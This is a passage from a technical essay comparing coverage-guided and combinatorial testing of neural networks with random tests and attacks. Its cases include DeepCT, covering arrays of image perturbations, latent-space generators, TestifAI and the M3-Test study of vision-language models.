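Tracking which configurations have occurred is worthwhile if coverage beats random targets, but adds nothing if the two do equally well. Comparing both with the classification margin would show whether targeting neuron states works better than attacking the class scores directly.

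The experiment has to run long enough for coverage-guided targets to differ from random ones. A seed input covers a quarter of all pair configurations, so at the start three out of four random targets are new. By the time DeepCT reached the third layer of the smaller network, it had covered 92% of the configurations, and only about one in 12 random targets would still have been new. That layer's tests produced 82% of the adversarial examples, so a shorter experiment could miss the stage at which coverage matters most.

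A budget of 0.15 may also be too large. If nearly every seed has an adversarial example that is easy to find, all three objectives will succeed almost every time. Smaller budgets, such as 0.02 and 0.05, would make differences between the objectives easier to see, as would counting the network runs needed to find the first adversarial example.

The 1,000 original seeds, including the fragile ones that the filter removed, would provide enough data, because a difference of ten percentage points between two success rates would be more than four times its standard error. With ten starts of 100 steps for each seed and objective, the experiment would take about two and a half hours at one millisecond per network run.

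A smaller test could use DeepCT's own solver. The tester would keep every neuron in its seed state and, for each of the nine incorrect classes, have the solver find the closest image on which that class scores at least as high as the correct one. This would take nine calls per seed, or eight to nine seconds at the speeds that Sun and colleagues measured. The test would miss adversarial examples that require a neuron to switch, so failure would be only weak evidence that neuron combinations are needed. But if it succeeded on most seeds, neuron combinations would be unnecessary for finding a first adversarial example.

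Harel-Canada and colleagues found that adding a single-neuron coverage term to an existing attack made it less successful. This is related evidence, but it does not show how pair targets perform alone.

### Varied failures and a stopping rule

A defender of coverage could argue that a test suite should do more than find one adversarial example quickly. An attack usually stops at its first success, and running it again may produce nearly the same image. Tests designed for coverage put the network into many different states, which could expose more kinds of failure and provide better examples for retraining.

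The reply is plausible, but Ma and colleagues did not measure how varied DeepCT's failures were. A tester can also get varied failures from attacks by targeting each of the nine wrong classes, starting from different random points, and continuing after the first success. A fair comparison would give DeepCT and these attacks the same computing time, then count the wrong classes and the clusters of similar failures that each found.

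Coverage also gives the tester a stopping point. An unsuccessful attack has no natural end, so the tester must set an arbitrary limit on steps and restarts, whereas DeepCT can stop when no targets are left. But running out of targets does not mean that the network is robust, as the two-input classifier shows at a budget of 0.3. The seed has n3 off, and DeepCT's solver would cover the missing state with an image at about a = 0.4, b = 0.4, where class 2 still has the highest score by about 2. Since n1 and n2 cannot switch, the seed and this image cover every reachable configuration, and DeepCT would finish without finding the adversarial example at a = 0.2, b = 0.6.

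In larger networks, DeepCT cannot determine whether a missing configuration is unreachable or just hard to reach. A verifier could settle this by treating the weighted sums of the two target neurons as the network's outputs and searching for an input within the budget that gives them the required signs. On the smaller DeepCT network, about 320 of the 18,112 configurations were still missing at the end. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take less than three hours per seed. The tester would then know exactly what share of the reachable configurations the suite had covered, but a single query to the same verifier could check directly whether the network is locally robust at that seed.

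## What changes when the combinations are taken over inputs instead of neurons?

A tester cannot set neurons directly, but can easily choose how much to blur or rotate an image. When the factors are properties of the input, covering arrays work as they do for ordinary software, and the tester can produce each row with an image editor instead of a solver. In the most direct comparison so far, covering arrays found somewhat more failures than the same number of random tests, but starting with the strongest perturbations found more than either.

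The failures also differ in kind from those DeepCT looked for. Moving an MNIST digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of a stroke white. A person hardly notices the move, but the pixel has changed by 1.0, far more than DeepCT's perturbation budget of 0.15. If the network misclassifies the image, that is a natural failure, an error on an input that could plausibly occur in use, rather than an adversarial example. Natural failures need a different oracle because no pixel limit guarantees that the correct answer has stayed the same. Somebody has to check, for example, that a heavily blurred 3 is still recognisable.

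### Sixteen tests instead of 64

Suppose a tester combines blur, brightness and rotation, each at four severities from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). Testing every combination takes 4³ = 64 tests. A 2-way covering array needs at least 16, because blur and brightness alone have 16 combinations. The following array achieves that minimum. Each cell is one test and gives the severity of the rotation:

| | Brightness 0 | Brightness 1 | Brightness 2 | Brightness 3 |
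|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Blur 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Blur 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Blur 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each rotation severity occurs once in every row and once in every column, so the 16 tests contain each of the 48 pairs of severities exactly once. They will find any failure that depends on one or two perturbations. But they include only 16 of the 64 triples, so they can miss a failure that depends on all three.

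In the bottom right of the table, where blur and brightness are both at severity 2 or 3, rotation is only at severity 0 or 1. If a network fails whenever all three perturbations are at severity 2 or 3, eight of the 64 combinations cause a failure, and the array includes none of them.

Sixteen random tests give no guarantee for pairs but would probably find that failure:

| The network fails when | Failing combinations | This array | 16 independent random tests | 16 different random tests |
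|---|---|---|---|---|
| one perturbation has a particular severity | 16 of 64 | 100% | 99% | 99.5% |
| two perturbations have particular severities | 4 of 64 | 100% | 64% | 69% |
| all three have particular severities | 1 of 64 | 25% on average | 22% | 25% |
| all three are at severity 2 or 3 | 8 of 64 | 0% | 88% | 91% |

The array has a clear advantage only in the second row. A tester would need 60 independent random tests to bring the expected number of missing pair values below one, and running all 64 combinations would take nearly the same effort.

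The 0% in the last row is a flaw of this particular array. Replacing each rotation severity r with 3 − r gives another array with the same pair coverage, and four of its tests have all three perturbations at severity 2 or 3. Two arrays with the same coverage can therefore differ greatly in the failures they find, and the coverage figure can't be used to tell which is better.

### Combined image transformations

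*DCT*, an early tool, draws its combinations of image transformations at random rather than from a covering array. It applies two to five kinds of transformation to each image, chosen from translation, scaling, rotation, contrast, brightness and blur. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) used three networks for MNIST and three for ImageNet, and counted a failure when the networks classified a transformed image differently. The tool also favours images that increase neuron coverage.

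The number of failures rose with the number of transformations. Added up over the three networks for each dataset, the results were:

| Kinds of transformation combined | Failures, MNIST | Failures, ImageNet | Running time, MNIST | Running time, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 862 | 2,874 | 2.18 | 270.8 |
| 3 | 1,792 | 3,855 | 5.5 | 361.7 |
| 4 | 2,659 | 5,639 | 10.8 | 509.2 |
| 5 | 3,862 | 7,664 | 21.9 | 720.4 |

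Wang and colleagues do not state the unit of time or how many images they tested in each row. If the times refer to the same runs as the failures, combining more transformations did not make the search more efficient. Failures per unit of time fell from 395 to 176 on MNIST and stayed at 10.6 on ImageNet. The higher failure counts could come from running more tests or from distorting the images more heavily.

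Wang and colleagues compare DCT with random testing only on neuron coverage, where they report that DCT scored 9.3% higher. They do not report how many failures the random tests found. Since neuron coverage is a poor guide to failures, the higher score is weak evidence that DCT selects better tests.

### Combinations of latent features

Transformations such as blur and rotation cover only the variations that a tester thinks of. A generative model can learn others from the data. One such model, the variational autoencoder, has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder network that turns such a list back into an image. One latent variable might control the thickness of a digit's strokes and another its slant, although nobody decides in advance what each will represent.

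*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) uses latent variables to define manifold combination coverage. The paper divides each variable's range into k sections that should be equally common, and counts the combinations of sections that a test suite reaches. For m latent variables, there are k^m possible combinations. The experiment used eight variables with three sections each, giving 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations.

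The measure distinguishes between test suites that have about the same neuron coverage. Images of a single digit reached between 14% and 30% of the combinations, while images of all ten digits reached 83.6%. Neuron coverage was about 73% in every case.

The latent variables are not completely free factors, however. If the 60,000 MNIST training images were spread evenly over the 6,561 combinations, they would be expected to miss fewer than one. They missed about 11%, or more than 700. A tester can still give the decoder any combination of values, but one that no real digit has may produce an image that is not a digit.

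Byun and Rayadurgam generated their tests at random rather than with their criterion. They drew random values for the 32 latent variables of a larger generator and ran the resulting images on a digit classifier. Collecting 1,000 apparent failures took 300,256 tests and about six minutes. A manual check confirmed 663 of them, and the rest were either confusing even to a person or mislabeled.

At that rate, 10,000 random tests would find about 22 valid failures, whereas DeepCT's random baseline found no adversarial examples with 10,000 tests on any of its 50 seeds. The two numbers measure different things because Byun and Rayadurgam drew a new digit for every test to look for natural failures among all plausible digits, while DeepCT's random tests all stayed close to a seed input.

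Random generation was not especially good at finding errors, either. The classifier got 0.33% of the generated images wrong, compared with about 0.85% of ordinary validation images (its validation accuracy was 99.15%). The generator's advantage is that it can produce as many new, labelled digits as the tester wants.

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) went further and used combinatorial testing to choose values for the latent variables. It divides the latent space into regions and uses a covering array to select combinations of them, with geometric constraints that let it target rare inputs. A variational autoencoder assumes that its latent variables follow independent normal distributions, so points far from the centre correspond to unusual images. With eight latent variables, for example, only 1% of random points lie more than about 4.5 standard deviations from the centre.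 A random sampler would need about 100 tests to get one, but a constrained array can place every test there.

Dola's *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* reports that CIT4DNN achieves 100% test adequacy and is cost-effective compared with other generators. A covering array should achieve 100% by construction, so this result does not show that the tests find more failures.

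In a later study, *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) counted the failures found by CIT4DNN and two other latent-space tools, SINVAD and their own LATTE. SINVAD changes latent variables step by step, often towards a decision boundary. LATTE moves an image's latent code part of the way towards that of an image from another class. Each tool generated 10,000 images per dataset, and an image counted as a failure if two trained networks disagreed on it.

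Duan and colleagues did not include a random baseline, but the accuracy of their networks provides a rough one. Two networks can disagree about an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most the sum of their error rates. The second column below applies this limit to 10,000 ordinary test images:

| Dataset | Most disagreements possible on ordinary images | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
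|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 229 | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 1,418 | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 826 | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

CIT4DNN produced at least 1.9 to 3.1 times as many disagreements as a random sample of ordinary images would, but the covering array may not be the reason. Rare images are harder to classify however a tester picks them, and a decoder may render them badly. Sampling latent points at random from the same rare regions would show how much the array adds.

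LATTE uses no combinations and found 1.8 to 3.8 times as many disagreements as CIT4DNN. LATTE is designed to generate images that lie between two classes, so some may be ambiguous. A disagreement about an image that is half 8 and half 9 is not clearly an error. Duan and colleagues also compare complete tools with different generative models, so the gap does not come only from how the tools select tests.

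### Combinations of labels

Some classifiers label every object in a photograph instead of choosing a single class. LV-CIT treats each label as a factor that is either present or absent, and uses combinatorial testing to choose which objects should appear together. For instance, a classifier trained mostly on photographs of surfboards next to people might miss a surfboard next to a dog.

Constraints matter even when a tester can set every factor, such as the labels for which kinds of object appear in an image. With 80 labels, each marked present or absent, ten tests are enough to cover every pair. But in the smallest array each object appears in half the tests, so an image would contain about 40 kinds of object on average. If a realistic image has at most four, it can show at most six pairs, and covering all 3,160 pairs takes at least 527 images.

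Random selection would do worse here than it does for unconstrained on/off factors. An image with four labels drawn at random has a 0.19% chance of including a given pair, so 527 such images would have a 63% chance of including it at least once. Whether it is worth covering the 37% of pairs that random selection would be expected to miss depends on how often a classifier fails on one specific pair of objects but recognises each object when it appears with others.

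### Predicting the effect of three perturbations from tests of two

TestifAI replaces the search for individual failures with an estimate of accuracy. In Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, a "test" applies one combination of severities to a whole dataset and measures

r = share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly

With three perturbations at six severities each, including zero, there are 216 such tests. One has no perturbation, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two perturbations and predicts the results of the other 125. A covering array would instead need only 36 tests to include every pair of severities, but those tests would usually apply all three perturbations at once, so they wouldn't isolate the effect of each perturbation and each pair as TestifAI's do.

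If perturbations act independently, multiplying the accuracies under each one predicts the accuracy under all of them together. For example, three perturbations that separately leave accuracy at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should together leave it at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. This assumes that the network makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. The driving-scene detector in the study scores 0.822 without any perturbation, so multiplication would predict 0.555 for three perturbations that have no effect. Dividing each score by the unperturbed score first would correct this.

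TestifAI avoids the problem by training a random forest of 100 decision trees on the results of the 91 tests. Arif and colleagues evaluated it on five tasks: digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions that may have the same meaning. They ran all 216 tests for each task to check the forest's predictions.

More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy. This figure includes the 91 tests used to train the forest. If all the larger errors were among the 125 unseen tests, up to 17% of those predictions could be off by more than 0.1. For the 27 tests with all three perturbations at severity 3 or above, the predicted average accuracy was off by at most 0.109 on any task.

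The main saving comes from skipping 125 of the 216 tests, which cuts network runs by 58%, from 2.16 million to 910,000 for the digit classifier. Stopping a test early once its running result had settled raised the total saving to between 62% and 83% on the four image tasks, but did not reduce runs further on the question pairs.

Arif and colleagues also compared their method of choosing training tests with random selection. They trained forests on between 10% and 100% of the tests, chosen either in order of the number of perturbations or at random from the full set, and repeated each experiment ten times. They extended the comparison to four perturbations, which give 1,296 tests. Only 171 of these have two perturbations or fewer. Ordered selection consistently gave lower prediction errors with fewer tests. For most tasks, 20 to 30% of the tests were enough.

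The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Arif and colleagues evaluated each forest on the tests it had not been trained on. Ordered selection leaves mostly tests with many perturbations, while random selection leaves a mixture, so the two errors are measured on different tests. Second, they chose the forest's settings using results from tests with three perturbations. Someone using the tool to avoid running such tests would not have those results.

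The forest also cannot predict an accuracy lower than the worst one measured in training, because each tree returns an average of results it has already seen. If every pair of perturbations leaves accuracy at 60% or more but some triple reduces it to 20%, the forest will still predict at least 60%. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI can misjudge effects that appear only with three or more perturbations, and suggest running a modest number of three-perturbation tests when a tester suspects such effects.

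The method also needs perturbations with a few meaningful severities, so according to the paper it does not apply to gradient-based adversarial attacks. Its results concern average accuracy under changes that are meant to be natural, though some are too strong to be. In the CIFAR-10 examples, some images were recognisable while others with the same automatic quality score were not, so a person still has to decide which severities are realistic.

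### Perturbing an image and a question together

The most detailed comparison of covering arrays with random tests comes from models that answer questions about images. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, used 1,500 questions and five ways to perturb each input:

- images: blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast
- questions: typing errors, neighbouring keys, confusions typical of text scanning (such as 0 for o), spacing and punctuation, and capital letters

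Each perturbation has four strengths, so each question has 20 image-only tests, 20 text-only tests and 20 × 20 = 400 joint tests. Wan and Wang ran all of them on four openly available models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, which produced about 2.6 million answers.

They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without any perturbation and in all 40 single-input tests, then looked for failures among the 400 joint tests. For the two strongest models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the joint tests failed, but 29% and 26% of the questions had at least one failure. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when either the image was slightly blurred or the question was lightly garbled, but answered "Brown" when both were changed.

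These are natural failures, since Wan and Wang did not search for perturbations that would mislead a model. Two reviewers checked 300 altered questions and found that all kept their meaning. When Wan and Wang reran tests on the Qwen models, about 90% of the tests that had failed did so again, while less than 1% of similar tests that had passed failed on the rerun. They also reviewed 71 cases in which a question's only failure was on one joint test, and judged 57 valid.

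With the full results in hand, they could calculate how many affected questions a smaller suite would have found. A covering array treats the image perturbation, its strength, the text perturbation and its strength as four factors. It needs 25 tests to cover every pair, because the two kinds of perturbation have 5 × 5 combinations. This is the share of affected questions found with 25 joint tests per question:

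| Model | Affected questions | Random selection | Covering array, average of 64 | Strongest first | Order learned from the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 89 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 117 | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 155 | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 170 | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

On average, covering arrays found 6 to 15 percentage points more affected questions than random selection. The comparison is mostly fair because both methods used the same questions, models and number of tests, but the strongest-first rule gave the arrays some help. About 45% of the joint tests leave one of the inputs unchanged, for example because a light text edit picks no word to alter. Wan and Wang replace these tests with the strongest remaining combinations. An array of 25 would have about 11 tests replaced, so part of its advantage may come from the replacements.

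The choice of array also matters, as in the example with 16 tests. All 64 arrays cover the same pairs, but for Qwen2.5-VL the best array found 61% of affected questions and the worst found 41%, slightly less than random selection. Strongest-first selection, which ignores pairs and tests the highest strengths first, beat the best array for every model.

Strong perturbations miss some failures too. Among questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed on another combination. One reason is that each strength is a separate set of edits, so a stronger typing error may fall on a different word and leave the word that mattered intact.

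Wan and Wang's best method ran the 400 combinations in order of how often each had caused failures in the other three models on different images. With ten tests per question, it found about 70% of the affected questions for the Qwen models, compared with 30% for strongest-first selection. Collecting the results needed for the ranking takes more than 300,000 model runs, so the method makes sense mainly for a developer who already has those results from testing previous models.

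### Whether these failures involve few factors

The assumption that a few factors trigger most faults often fails for the questions affected in M3-Test if "a few" means two. If a question failed whenever two factors took particular values, such as blur with neighbouring-key errors at any strength, every covering array would find it. Yet for each model, at least one array missed more than half of the affected questions. The missed questions must therefore fail only at particular values of three or all four factors.

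The number of failing tests supports this. A failure that depends on only two of the four factors would occur in at least 16 of the 400 joint tests, but affected questions failed about seven on average for Qwen2.5-VL and six or seven for Qwen3-VL.

TestifAI's results seem to suggest the opposite, since tests with two perturbations predicted the effect of three fairly well. The difference is that TestifAI predicts average accuracy, while M3-Test follows individual questions. The averages in M3-Test are just as regular. If the effects of perturbing the image and the question simply add up, the loss of accuracy from both should be twice the average loss from one:

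| Model | Accuracy without perturbation | Average loss, one input perturbed | Predicted loss, both perturbed | Measured loss, both perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.33% | 1.33 points | 2.66 points | 2.75 points |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.13% | 1.23 points | 2.46 points | 2.50 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.47% | 2.09 points | 4.18 points | 4.19 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.60% | 1.32 points | 2.64 points | 2.64 points |

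The prediction is almost exact for all four models, including the three with hidden joint failures on more than a quarter of the questions. A tester can therefore estimate a model's accuracy on blurred photographs with mistyped questions by measuring the two effects separately and adding them, but has to run the combinations to find out which questions will fail.

Covering pairs is most useful between these two cases, when specific pairs cause failures, each factor has many values, and each test is expensive. In M3-Test, covering all triples would guarantee finding failures that depend on three factors, but it would take at least 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 tests per question, a quarter of the full set.

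Wider evidence on how many factors it takes to cause a failure would require a count like the one Kuhn and colleagues made for ordinary software. For example, a tester could take each of DCT's failures with five transformations, remove the transformations one at a time, and record the smallest set that still causes the failure. Wang and colleagues report only that more transformations produced more failures, which would happen whether each failure needed all five or just one strong rotation.
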